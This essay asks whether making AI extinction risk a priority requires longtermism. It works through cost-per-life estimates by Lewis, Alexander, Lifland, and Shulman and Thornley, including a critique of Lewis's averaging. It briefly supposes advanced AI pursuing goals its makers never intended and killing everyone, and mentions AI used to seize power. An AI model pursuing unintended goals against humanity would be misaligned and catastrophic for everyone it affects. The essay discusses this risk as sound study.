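# Does giving priority to AI risk require longtermism? The arguments from people alive today

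## The longtermist case for reducing extinction risk, and Lewis's 2018 estimate without it

Longtermism is the view that protecting the interests of future generations should be a key moral priority, and strong longtermism is the view that it should be the key priority. Many people who worry that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone are longtermists of some kind, and they have often measured how bad this would be by counting the people who would never be born. But the disaster would also kill the roughly eight billion people alive today, and a present-people argument counts only the harms and benefits to them. Whether such an argument is enough to make AI risk a priority depends partly on ethics and, to a surprising degree, on arithmetic.

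Existential risk includes extinction and any other permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Toby Ord is an Oxford philosopher who helped start effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) counts a collapse of civilisation with no recovery and a lock-in to some failed form of society, but not dark ages that would eventually end. He thinks biotechnology and advanced AI may pose a much greater risk over the coming century than nuclear war or climate change.

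### The astronomical waste argument

The classic statement of the longtermist case is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Bostrom put the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, at roughly 10¹³. If an average star could support ten billion people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people, and each second's delay in settling it would forgo more than 10¹³ lives. If minds could run on computers, the loss would rise to about 10²⁹ lives a second. His argument requires only that these losses be huge, not that either figure be exact.

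Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should put reducing existential risk before everything else, including faster space settlement. Galaxies last for billions of years, and nothing people do now is likely to shift the date of settlement by more than years or decades, whereas extinction would lose the whole future. If that future would last one billion years, with the same amount of good in each, one percent of it is ten million years' worth, so cutting existential risk by one percentage point makes up for ten million years of delay. The use of the phrase *astronomical waste* has since changed. According to its entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, writers who cite it for longtermism typically mean the loss from extinction, not the loss from delay.

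The argument rests on the total view in population ethics, the study of how to value outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. On the total view, creating a happy life is as good as adding the same amount of happy life to someone who already exists. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley imagines a donor with $4,500. The Against Malaria Foundation would use it to save a child, who would then live 70 more good years. The Nuclear Threat Initiative would use it to raise humanity's chance of surviving the century by one in ten quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶), a change too small for anyone to detect. If a surviving humanity would have 10¹⁷ good lives of 70 years each, the second gift adds ten lives in expectation, or 700 years, which is ten times as much as the first.

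### Leaving future people out

Many people resist this conclusion, and the most natural way to do so is to hold a person-affecting view. On these views, outcomes matter through their effects on particular people, so creating happy people has little or no value in itself. Without the future lives, Thornley's example includes only today's population, who have very roughly 250 billion years of life left between them. A 10⁻¹⁶ share of that is about 13 minutes, compared with 70 years from the malaria charity.

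The longtermist argument can succeed even when tractability, the amount by which a given sum of money or work reduces a risk, is almost zero. Arguments from people alive today succeed only where money reduces the risk by far more than one part in ten quadrillion.

Person-affecting views differ over whom to count. On presentism, only people alive now matter in the full sense. Necessitarianism counts everyone who will exist whatever we do, but in practice this adds few people from future generations. Almost any large action changes who meets whom and when they conceive, and so which people are born. Bostrom noted that, fetuses and fertilised eggs aside, our choices would typically not affect the well-being of any future person. Some philosophers avoid this result by pairing the people in one outcome with counterparts in another, while others accept it. The researcher Carl Shulman has questioned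 whether the number of "necessary" people is small. In *Person-affecting views may be dominated by possibilities of large future populations* (2019), he listed life-extending technology, contact with distant aliens and the splitting of one person into several as ways it might turn out to be extremely large.

Thornley explains that many people find it implausible that future misery doesn't matter, so they prefer an asymmetric view on which extra miserable lives matter and extra happy ones do not. Anyone who applies that view to the whole future may conclude that extinction would be good. The estimates below exclude all future people, including those whose lives would be miserable.

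Bostrom also considered what a person-affecting utilitarian should do. Sudden extinction would take an average of perhaps 40 years from each of the six billion people then alive. He placed that loss in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease, and considered it very important but not dominant. But he added that if people now living have even a 1% chance of surviving into an age of vastly longer and better lives, they have an enormous stake in both avoiding catastrophe and reaching that age soon, because older people will die before it arrives if it is delayed.

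### What "priority" can mean

Ord bases his case on five grounds, listed in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *ethics of existential risk*: the future, the present, the past (a duty to the generations who built what we inherited), civilizational virtue (a prudent species would not take such risks) and cosmic significance (we may be the only intelligent life in the universe). In a Future of Life Institute podcast on *The Precipice* (2020), he called the reasons rooted in the present the most obvious, though the long-term future moves him most.

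A ground for concern is not yet a ranking. The same forum entry separates the question whether a moral view approves of reducing existential risk from the question whether it would put that work ahead of other work. For AI it helps to divide things further, because "AI risk is a priority" can stand for any of three conclusions:

- Society should spend more on AI safety than it does now. This needs only that the next dollar buy more than society gets for its money elsewhere.
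- AI safety is the best use of a charitable dollar. Here the work has to beat every rival, including cheap health programmes in poor countries.
- Governments or developers should delay advanced AI. That depends on what people lose by waiting, as well as on how much danger the delay removes.

One can accept some of these and reject others. In the podcast, Ord wanted far more effort to go into reducing existential risk but advised against trying to slow technology down. He thought that if one country held back, others would go ahead, and that the few people who cared about the long-term future would mostly annoy those they hoped to persuade.

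### Lewis's model

In April 2018 Gregory Lewis tried to put a price on the present-people case. Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, dealt with extinction from any cause and did not single out AI. The model is short enough to follow by hand:

1. The world has 7.6 billion people with a mean age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. If everyone died tomorrow, each would lose 32.5 years on average, or 247 billion life-years in all.
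2. The risk of extinction is 1% over the century, spread evenly, so 0.0001 in any one year.
3. Spending $1 billion in a year cuts that year's risk by a hundredth, from 0.0001 to 0.000099. The difference is one in a million.
4. One millionth of 247 billion is 247,000 life-years. At $1 billion, each costs about $4,000.

Lewis's published results look different. He gave an expected benefit of around 330,000 life-years and a mean cost of $9,200 per life-year, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000. The benefit and mean cost are puzzling together at first, because gaining more life-years for the same billion dollars should lower the cost of each one.

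The explanation lies in Lewis's use of Guesstimate, a spreadsheet tool that accepts a range in place of a single value, draws thousands of random samples and averages the results. The discussion under his post shows that he entered the one-hundredth cut as a range from 0.005 to 0.02. That range averages a little above 0.01, which explains part of the rise from 247,000. The cost is higher because he averaged the cost per life across the samples, when he should have divided the cost by the average number of lives saved. Another forum post, *Probability distributions of Cost-Effectiveness can be misleading*, gives the example of a project that costs $10,000 and is equally likely to save 1, 100 or 199 lives. It saves 100 on average, so anyone who funds many such projects pays $100 per life. But the cost per life in the three cases is $10,000, $100 and about $50, and the first case raises the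 mean to nearly $3,400.

If C is a fixed cost and X an uncertain benefit, the mean of C/X is at least as large as C divided by the mean of X. Cost-effectiveness estimates should use the second quantity, which Stinnett and Paltiel (1997), in *Estimating CE ratios under second-order uncertainty*, showed follows directly from the theory of cost-effectiveness analysis. Dividing Lewis's $1 billion by his 330,000 life-years gives about $3,000 per life-year, a third of his headline figure.

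Lewis worked from the higher number, around $10,000 per life-year, and judged existential risk reduction "still a good buy", better than marginal healthcare spending in rich countries. He doubted that it was the best buy on a person-affecting view and thought we should be suspicious if it were. The correction to $3,000 strengthens the first judgement but probably doesn't change the second, since a single life-year would still cost about as much as the low end of what commenters then quoted for saving a whole life through the Against Malaria Foundation. So the model supports spending more on existential risk reduction, but not the claim that this is the best use of a charitable dollar. It has no bearing on whether to delay the technology, because it leaves out what people would gain from it. Thornley, posting under the forum name EJT (2024), made a similar point years later in *My favourite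 arguments against person-affecting views*, writing that if such views are true, effective altruists are probably spending far too much on existential risk.

Lewis also argued that a middling result matters to people who are uncertain about population ethics, as most should be. One way to handle that uncertainty is to imagine a parliament in which each moral view holds seats in proportion to one's confidence in it. If the person-affecting delegates consider risk reduction worthless, they will oppose all spending on it. If they consider it good but not the best option available, the parliament will value it more highly than in the first case, however many seats they hold.

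### Testing the inputs

Lewis's figure for tractability is a guess adapted from another guess. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) estimated that bringing the world's health systems up to international standards would cost about $250 billion over a century, and assumed that this would cut existential risk from biological weapons by 1%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie chose such a low number because an attacker bent on extinction would design a disease to defeat medical countermeasures. Lewis assumed that $100 billion a century would buy the same proportional cut in extinction risk from every source. He thought both his inputs were conservative by the standards of people in the field.

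The size of the risk is just as open. With everything else at Lewis's point values, the cost per life-year moves as follows:

| Extinction risk per century | Cut in one year's risk for $1 billion | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | $4,000 |
| 10% | 1% | $400 |
| 1% | 0.1% | $40,000 |
| 10% | 0.1% | $4,000 |

Ord's own estimate of existential risk for the century, one in six, would bring the cost to about $240 if all of that risk were extinction risk. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's results were also sensitive to the estimate of risk when they discounted future years at 1% to 5%, which also removes most of the far future. With risks taken from a survey of conference participants, a life-year cost between $770 and $52,000, below the $100,000 that rich countries typically consider reasonable. With their two more conservative models of the risk, it cost between $110,000 and $16 million.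 As Lewis observed, disagreements this large are mostly about facts and have little to do with population ethics.

The estimate depends even more on how long the spending lowers risk. One reader of Lewis's post treated the $1 billion as a single payment that lowers risk for the whole century, and got about $40 per life-year. Lewis replied that he meant $1 billion every year. Another commenter did the calculation for AI alone, assuming a one-in-ten chance that AI kills everyone within 50 years and an extra $1 billion of safety research that cuts this chance by a hundredth. That saves eight million lives in expectation, at $125 each. The cost per life-year is about a thousand times lower than Lewis's $4,000, because the yearly risk is twenty times his and the $1 billion lowers risk for fifty years instead of one. The commenter offered these numbers as those of someone with a strong personal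 conviction about AI risk, and did not fully share that optimism.

The $125 figure also doesn't reflect how much estimates of this kind depend on when the danger comes, as well as on its size. People now alive will grow old and die whatever happens to AI, and a presentist view does not count their replacements. When a reader raised the mean age in Lewis's model from 38 to 48, to represent the same spending ten years later, the cost rose from about $9,000 to $12,000 per life-year. If a catastrophe came in fifty years, many of today's eight billion people would already be dead and most of the rest would be near the end of their lives. Lewis accepted that the view therefore implies a short time horizon, and that his figure is too favourable if extinction risk is lower now than it will be later.

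Lewis suggested that necessitarianism might bring later victims back into the count, since a bomb with a thousand-year timer surely harms the people it kills. Shulman replied the same day that different people will be conceived if we act differently, so the view would have to count population sizes or counterparts instead of particular people.

Lewis's estimate also assumes that a death is bad in proportion to the years of life lost. Some philosophers discount those years according to how weakly a person is connected to their future self. Lewis doubted that this discount would be large, but conceded that a large one might make the result about ten times worse, in which case the work would probably not be a good buy. On the Epicurean view that death does not harm the person who dies, almost none of the benefits in the model would count.

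Other omissions point the opposite way. Two days after the post appeared, a commenter argued that work against extinction also prevents smaller catastrophes, such as an engineered pathogen that kills 100 million people, and that these are so much more likely that counting them might raise the value of the work tenfold. Extinction in Lewis's model kills 76 times as many people, so if the money cuts both risks by the same proportion, the smaller disaster must be 76 times as likely as extinction just to double the benefit. If the risk of extinction is 1% a century, the smaller disaster would need a 76% chance. But the work may cut the smaller risk by a larger proportion. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that better health systems would cut deaths from ordinary biological attacks by 20%, against 1% for existential risk. If the 20% held for a disaster with 100 million dead, it would need to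 be only about four times as likely as extinction to double the benefit, and about 34 times as likely to raise it tenfold. Doubling looks plausible for pandemics, but a tenfold gain seems too high. Whether AI safety work has a similar added benefit depends on how likely AI disasters short of extinction are, and on whether the same research would prevent them.

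## The case restated without longtermism in 2022, and the test of its numbers

In spring 2022, longtermism was becoming the public name for much of effective altruism. The movement had a Long-Term Future Fund, and one of its founders, the philosopher William MacAskill, was about to publish *What We Owe the Future*, which makes the case for longtermism. The blogger Scott Alexander thought the word rarely helped. In an April forum post, *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022), he argued that anyone who wants the public to take AI risk seriously should talk about the risk and leave out the philosophy.

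Alexander started from Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* report, which gave a 10% chance of transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did) by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. If that AI pursued goals its makers never intended, he wrote, it might kill "you and everyone you know", and readers under about 50 could expect to be around when it happened. Yet effective altruists often opened by asking whether their listeners should care as much about descendants in the year 30,000 as about themselves. Perhaps they should, but people can want to stay alive without settling that question. He argued that this opening also leads people to debate whether we can affect the distant future, when they should be asking whether there is really a high chance that we will all die soon.

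The forecast is now out of date. In late 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expected AI to be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). By contrast, experts surveyed that spring for the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median date of 2050 for AI that outperforms most professionals, assuming it arrives before 2100 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

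### Two calculations

Alexander accepted that longtermists and thoughtful "short-termists" could disagree about what to fund. A longtermist might care about a policy that adds 0.01% a year to economic growth for centuries, or about slowly improving society's values. But he saw few longtermists working on such things, because most expected AI to end or transform civilisation within a hundred years.

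Alexander had to invent a case in which longtermists and people who count only present lives would clearly disagree. In it, a donor can either lift one billion people out of poverty for certain or buy a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, both options are worth as much as preventing 100 million deaths. A donor who counts only present people should therefore be indifferent, while a longtermist should try to prevent the war. Alexander admitted that he had made the poverty relief certain only to get this result, and that real donors almost never have such an option.

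Alexander then compared costs. A one-in-a-million chance of saving a world of seven billion people is worth 7,000 lives. The charities recommended by GiveWell, an organisation that looks for the cheapest ways to save lives, could save that many for about $30 million. So a donor who ignores future people should still choose to fund work on existential risk whenever $30 million would reduce the risk by more than one in a million. Alexander thought it could probably reduce the risk by much more. But he also thought that nobody can reliably calculate probabilities so small, which makes it hard to see how he could be confident in that estimate.

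His threshold makes it easy to compare other people's guesses. Lewis had assumed that a one-in-a-million cut in risk costs $1 billion, which is 33 times the threshold for competing with GiveWell's charities. A few months later, the forecaster Eli Lifland used an estimate for AI that implies a cost of $3 million, a tenth of the threshold. Neither figure was measured, and the difference between them accounts for most of the disagreement about charitable priorities.

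### Nanda's and Yglesias's versions

Neel Nanda had argued this way before Alexander. In *Post 45*, a February 2022 blog essay, he urged effective altruists to cut their introductory pitch to two claims: that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction in his lifetime, and that biological risks have at least a 0.1% chance. His own estimate for AI was probably 10–20%. When a commenter pointed out the resemblance between the two arguments, Alexander apologised for accidentally plagiarising Nanda. Nanda had recently joined the AI company Anthropic to work on safety. He doesn't really identify as a longtermist and is vaguely sympathetic to person-affecting views, but believes that neither makes much difference to what he should do.

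Even a 1% chance that AI kills eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths, which is enough to justify attention. But Nanda did not estimate how tractable the problem is, and he acknowledged that someone could accept his two claims and still reasonably consider global poverty or factory farming a bigger problem. He also worried that a movement focused only on AI and pandemics might miss the next major problem.

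The journalist Matthew Yglesias took up the argument later that year in Slow Boring's *What's long-term about “longtermism”?*. He imagined people on a bednet programme discovering a malaria parasite that will very likely wipe out humanity within our lifetimes. They would have to persuade the public that the parasite exists, but they would not need to defend the worldview that led them to study malaria. Yglesias thought AI was similar. The controversial claim is the factual one, that current research may well kill us within decades. If that is true, it matters under almost any set of values.

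This argument works well when the probability of catastrophe is high. One commenter under Alexander's post asked what happens if the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next 30 years is only one in a thousand. AI may still be the most important problem for a longtermist, but that is much less clear for anyone else. He thought the arguments for higher probabilities were mostly brittle, and said his own estimate came from years of work he couldn't compress into a few paragraphs.

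### MacAskill's reply

MacAskill replied in a long comment on the post. He agreed that society should spend more on preventing global catastrophes, writing that they are enormously important even to someone who cares only about the next 20 years and that a sane world would be doing far more about them. But he doubted that people with and without longtermist values agree on what is best to do, and thought that any agreement they now have could easily break down as funding grows or the evidence changes.

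His main advice was to promote goals rather than means. If campaigners tell people to eat less meat for their health, some will replace beef with chicken, which takes far more animals for the same amount of meat. Environmentalists who opposed nuclear power in the 1970s left their movement hostile to one of the best sources of clean energy. Sharing a goal lets people change course when the facts change, which they may not do if they have learned only to support a particular means.

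MacAskill gave examples of how this could happen with existential risk. Supporters who joined because they feared extinction might neglect a future in which humans keep control of AI but use it to lock in bad values, which he thought would account for a large share of what we stand to lose. If AI progress slowed for ten years, they might move to unrelated work, and the people who had raised the alarm would look foolish. A supporter who isn't a longtermist might also notice how good aligned AI would be for people alive today (MacAskill mentioned "a digital immortality of bliss"), decide that the risk is small by comparison, and become an accelerationist, someone who wants AI built faster.

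The last possibility is the most serious for an argument based on people alive today, because it could reverse the conclusion about delay. Bostrom had discussed the losses from delay in 2003, and others have since made a detailed case for speed.

MacAskill considered it an empirical question which message persuades people. The research organisation Rethink Priorities had tested some messages on the educated public. According to MacAskill, longtermism and existential risk did about equally well, and "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" both did better than "existential risk". AI came last among about ten dangers when people said how much the government should prepare for each. The most popular messages mentioned future pandemics and other threats to humanity's long-term future, the chance that one's children or grandchildren will face some disaster, and a good future for one's children.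 Another commenter replied that two of these are mainly about risk, which favours Alexander. But all of them also mention descendants or the long term, so they don't really settle the matter. MacAskill preferred to promote both ideas and see which became popular.

Nanda replied that anyone who works on AI risk must accept the arguments about AI, whatever they think of the distant future, so starting with longtermism gives them another claim to accept without making the AI arguments easier to accept. He thought very few people accept those arguments and then choose another problem because they don't care about future people. He was more worried about people who accept them but stay away because the field seems to require a position in moral philosophy. He conceded that it is harder to persuade people of AI risk than of longtermism, and that longtermists might come to accept AI risk through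 the friends they make in effective altruism. He also limited his argument mostly to careers, since changing the values of a whole society is a different task.

Nanda seems right about recruitment, but his reply doesn't address acceleration, and recruits who join for the sake of people alive today are the ones MacAskill expected to change sides.

### Lifland's test

In August 2022 Lifland set out to check whether AI would still come out on top if only current lives counted. He was suspicious of the idea that caring equally about future people and not caring about them at all should lead to the same work. His estimates were as follows:

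| Type of work | Main assumption | Cost per current life saved |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk | $3 billion removes 1% of a 10% risk to 8 billion people | $375 |
| Animal welfare | About ten times as cost-effective as bednets | $450 (human-life equivalent) |
| Biological risk | A published estimate of about $104,000, lowered roughly a hundredfold | $1,000 |
| Nuclear war | $25 billion removes 1% of a 40% chance of a war that kills 5 billion | $1,250 |
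| Bednets | GiveWell's estimate at the time | $4,500 |

The $3 billion figure was based on a guess that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours had made several years earlier, that another $100 million a year would reduce AI risk by 1%. Lifland assumed that the spending would last 30 years and that the 1% was relative, so that a 10% risk would fall to 9.9%. This would save eight million lives in expectation, the same number as in the AI estimate under Lewis's post, but at three times the price. If 80,000 Hours had meant a full percentage point, each life would cost $37.50.

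In Lifland's estimates, AI work ranks first, saving lives at one-twelfth of the cost per life of bednets. He nevertheless concluded that strongly prioritising existential risk may require caring about future people, because the estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. For biological risk, he started with Millett and Snyder-Beattie's $250 billion and chose the optimistic end of a range, partly because the same work would prevent smaller pandemics. For nuclear war, he used $25 billion. With the original $250 billion, nuclear work would cost $12,500 per life and rank below bednets. The AI figure is no more reliable. If the risk is 1% instead of 10%, and the same spending reduces it by the same proportion, the cost per life rises to $3,750. At the sceptical commenter's estimate of one in a thousand, it rises to $37,500.

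Lifland also gave a figure of $125 to $1,250 per life for existential risk work in general, based on a proposed fund that would pay between $100 million and $1 billion to cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points. One reader objected that this is a price somebody suggested paying, and that it doesn't show that anyone can deliver such a reduction at that price. If GiveWell offered to support any programme that saves a life for $500, that wouldn't mean such a programme existed.

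In the animal row, most of the birds that benefit from a reform hatch after the donation, because farmed chickens live from about 40 days to two years. A strict presentist should therefore give them little or no weight. Other readers thought that $450 was far too pessimistic, because the estimate behind it valued animals in proportion to their neuron counts. The comparison with bednets also needs a correction for the ageing of today's population.

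Alexander replied that he wasn't sure what the numbers were for. He argued that ordinary people choosing between saving everyone they love and giving chickens bigger cages wouldn't consult a table. Effective altruists at the time spent more on global health than on animals and AI combined, so they weren't following either philosophy very closely. A perfect philosopher would have to answer many other questions before reaching longtermism, such as whether human extinction would be partly good because it would end factory farming. Alexander said his own view rested on a simple intuition that losing the human race would be worse than even many billions of deaths.

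Lifland pointed out that the original post had not mentioned this intuition. He thought it somewhat dishonest to leave it out when asking others to give their careers to preventing extinction, if it is a large part of why someone works on the problem. This is a good objection to the claim that longtermism makes no difference to charitable priorities, but a much weaker one to telling voters and officials that AI might kill them, because that is true or false whatever else the speaker believes.

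Yglesias gave Lifland a different answer, that prioritising is often "a little bit fake". He believed AI risk was serious and did nearly everything he could about it, which for a columnist meant writing about it occasionally, since writing about it every day would only bore his readers. He also gave 10% of his subscription revenue to GiveWell's recommended charities, and neither activity interfered with the other. Lifland accepted this for Yglesias but not for most people choosing a career, who can't do two full-time jobs.

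### Diminishing returns

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, raised what may be the most important objection to the AI row. He wrote that the first $1 billion spent on existential risk was probably very cost-effective, but that the world would spend at least tens of billions over the following decades. A donor today adds to the end of that sum, where a dollar might achieve 10 to 100 times less. Todd thought that someone who ignored future people could therefore easily prefer bednets, but that governments should still spend much more on existential risk just to protect their own citizens. Lifland wasn't sure that the objection applied to AI safety, since a field without settled methods may not have any easy gains to use up first.

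AI safety now receives far more money. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate that effective altruists spent about $40 million on it in 2019. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, reported in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it had committed $168 million to the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. The totals for the funders listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) are roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. These totals count some grants twice and leave out most of what companies and governments spend.

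Saving a life with malaria nets has also become a little more expensive. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) puts the cost at about $5,500, and at $3,500 to $4,500 for its other top programmes. Alexander's one-in-a-million cut in risk would now save about 8,000 people. At those prices it is worth between $28 million and $44 million, so his figure of $30 million is still within the range.

Lifland's estimate of $375 per life saved has probably held up less well. Suppose it was right when the field spent $100 million a year, and that returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of yearly spending removes the same amount of risk. The value of an extra dollar is then inversely proportional to total spending. At $1.85 billion a year, saving a life would cost about $6,900, more than with bednets. This is only an illustration, and a higher estimate of the risk or better ideas for reducing it would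 lower the cost again. But growth in funding alone could eliminate the cost advantage that AI work had over bednets in 2022.

Comparing lives also ignores age. Malaria mostly kills children under five. A child saved from it gains 70 years in Thornley's example, while the average victim of extinction loses 32.5 in Lewis's model. On these figures, even at the original $375 per life, AI safety is about 7 times as cost-effective as today's bednets per life-year, compared with 15 times per life.

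Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that a lack of staff time is the main limit on its own growth. A funder that is expanding quickly has a motive to believe this, and Coefficient Giving has published no cost per life that could go into Lifland's table. But if it is right, skilled people are scarcer than money, so the case for a career in AI safety is now stronger than the case for a donation.

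### Public framing since 2022

Warnings about AI have since become more direct. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many leading researchers and the heads of several AI companies signed it, and it didn't mention future generations. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have warned about AI for many years, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026 and a Transformative AI Fund took its place, although Manifund reports that the old fund's managers partly blamed institutional friction over certain kinds of grants, not the name.

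Longtermists seem to have moved the other way. In May 2026 Michelle Hutchinson, who has long worked in effective altruism, observed that they now focus less on extinction and more on dangers that most people would survive, especially a small group using AI to seize extreme power. She thought there were some good reasons for this. AI systems understand human wishes better than many people expected, and progress has been slow enough for ambitious people to plan but perhaps too fast for governments to stop them. She also suspected social causes, because a broad coalition can agree more easily about tyranny than about extinction. MacAskill replied with a survey he had run at a summit that February, where participants ranked AI-enabled concentration of power above misaligned AI. Only 16 people answered, and he warned against reading much into it.

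If we count only people alive today, a permanent dictatorship carries less weight than extinction. It would harm the eight billion of us but leave most of us alive, and nearly everyone who had to live under it would be born later.

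## Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit argument for governments, 2023 to 2025

Benjamin Todd had suggested that governments should spend much more on existential risk even if they care only about their own citizens. Shulman and Thornley tried to show this in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, first posted in 2023 and revised in 2025. They used cost-benefit analysis (CBA), in which a policy passes if its benefits, expressed in money, exceed its costs. The American judge Richard Posner had argued along similar lines in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), and in 2015 the risk researcher Seth Baum argued that we can justify more work against catastrophes without appealing to the far future.

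Shulman and Thornley find two faults in the longtermist argument as a guide to policy. First, many people reject its premise that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. Second, it would justify extreme sacrifices by people now alive for tiny reductions in risk. Governments might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly dangerous technologies, or keep people in sealed underground colonies and train them to rebuild civilisation. They would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for this, and no democratic government could keep such a policy for long.

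### The calculation

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They take their main estimates for the next hundred years from Ord: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.9 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, which leaves a 17% chance of catastrophe. Spread evenly over the century, that is 1.85% a decade. A catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, so an American has about a 1% chance of dying in one in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

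They then list measures the US government could fund, including prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, a network to detect new pathogens in waste water, nuclear diplomacy, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect the whole package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points (pp).

Shulman and Thornley value reductions in the risk of death using the value of a statistical life (VSL). Suppose people will pay $1,180 on average to lower their chance of dying this year by one in 10,000. Ten thousand of them would together pay $11.8 million to prevent one expected death, so the VSL is $11.8 million. US agencies estimate the VSL mainly from the extra wages people earn in dangerous jobs. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range that started at about $7 million.

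A 0.1pp cut in the risk of catastrophe lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055pp. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each. CBA discounts later benefits, so Shulman and Thornley apply a rate of 7% a year, assuming that the government pays everything at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. That leaves $646 billion. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans alive in 2025, and their share is worth $517 billion. The package therefore passes the cost-benefit test even if it gives no weight to foreigners and future people.

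Other assumptions give very different margins:

| Assumptions | Value of the cut in risk | Benefit per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1pp, $7 million VSL, 7% discount rate | $646 billion | $1.60 |
| The same, for Americans now alive | $517 billion | $1.30 |
| 0.1pp, $100,000 per life-year, 7% | $412 billion | $1.03 |
| 0.5pp, $7 million VSL, 7% | $3.2 trillion | $8 |
| 0.5pp, $11.8 million VSL, 3% | $8.05 trillion | $20 |

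Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate than 0.1. Using it, they conclude that the benefits are more than 5 times the costs on cautious assumptions about everything else, and more than 20 times on reasonable ones. They don't count smaller disasters, which the same measures would also help prevent.

But Shulman and Thornley don't derive either figure. They ask the reader to imagine a huge set of worlds that match what we know about ours in 2025, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This makes the estimate easier to picture but adds no evidence for it. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is about a twentieth of the decade's risk, which seems plausible for $400 billion, but a cut of 0.5 points is more than a quarter of it and would be a remarkable success for any government programme.

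### Where the money goes

Shulman and Thornley list costs of $319.6 billion, which they round up to $400 billion. The list includes about $300 billion for biosecurity and up to $10 billion each for nuclear and AI measures, so a reader could accept the whole calculation and learn very little about AI.

The biosecurity measures can also be justified without guessing at the risk of an unprecedented disaster. Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate, so lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. The measures would cost slightly less than that. Pandemics this bad have occurred about once a century, so this reduction means preventing one in five.

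AI has no such record, but Shulman and Thornley's figures allow a separate test, which they do not carry out themselves. If a 0.1pp cut in risk is worth $646 billion, then spending $10 billion on AI safety and governance pays for itself if it cuts risk by about 0.0015pp, or one in 65,000. At Ord's estimate of 10% a century, AI contributes about 1.05pp to the decade's risk, and the spending would have to remove only one part in 700 of that contribution. If the danger is as low as one in a thousand over 30 years, the spending would have to remove about a twentieth of it. Lifland assumed in 2022 that $3 billion could cut the total risk from AI by 0.1pp. At that rate, $10 billion would achieve over 200 times the required cut.

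More public spending on AI safety can therefore be justified despite quite serious doubts about the risk and about how well the work would reduce it. Donations are much harder to justify, because a programme that only just passed this cost-benefit test would save about 77,000 lives worldwide in expectation at $130,000 each, more than twenty times what GiveWell's charities need to save a life.

### Ord's objections to the numbers

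Toby Ord, who commented at length on the 2023 version, was sympathetic to its main claim but thought the estimates didn't quite support it. Cost-benefit analysis measures what each extra dollar achieves. If the package as a whole only just passes, its less effective parts probably fail, and a government that followed the test would fund a smaller package. Officials also tend to distrust large spending decisions that depend on educated guesses.

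Thornley agreed that a fuller analysis should look at each part separately. He said that the published calculation used the lowest VSL, the highest discount rate and a rounded-up cost, and that with more reasonable assumptions each measure would plausibly pass on its own. Ord answered that they should then use those assumptions, and Thornley wrote the paragraph with the more generous ratios in response. On the guesswork, Thornley said that an unbiased speculative estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. That is true, but people who publish estimates of extinction risk were often already worried about it, so it is hard to know whether their estimates are unbiased.

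Ord also pointed out that the argument is much weaker outside the United States. Britain has a fifth of the population and, on his figures, a VSL about a fifth as large, so the same package would be worth about 1/25 as much to it. Even the ratio of 20 would fall to 0.8. Thornley suggested that countries could share the cost. Ord replied that such agreements are notoriously hard to reach, and that relying on them weakens the argument that longtermism isn't needed. Thornley cited the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, as a hopeful precedent. In that case, CBA suggested that the United States would gain by acting alone and gain more if others joined.

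### How US agencies value lives now

The official value of a life has risen since 2021. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), on a page updated in March 2026, gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. At that value and a 7% discount rate, the 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk is worth about $1.3 trillion, and a cut of less than 0.0008 percentage points would be enough to justify the cost of the AI measures.

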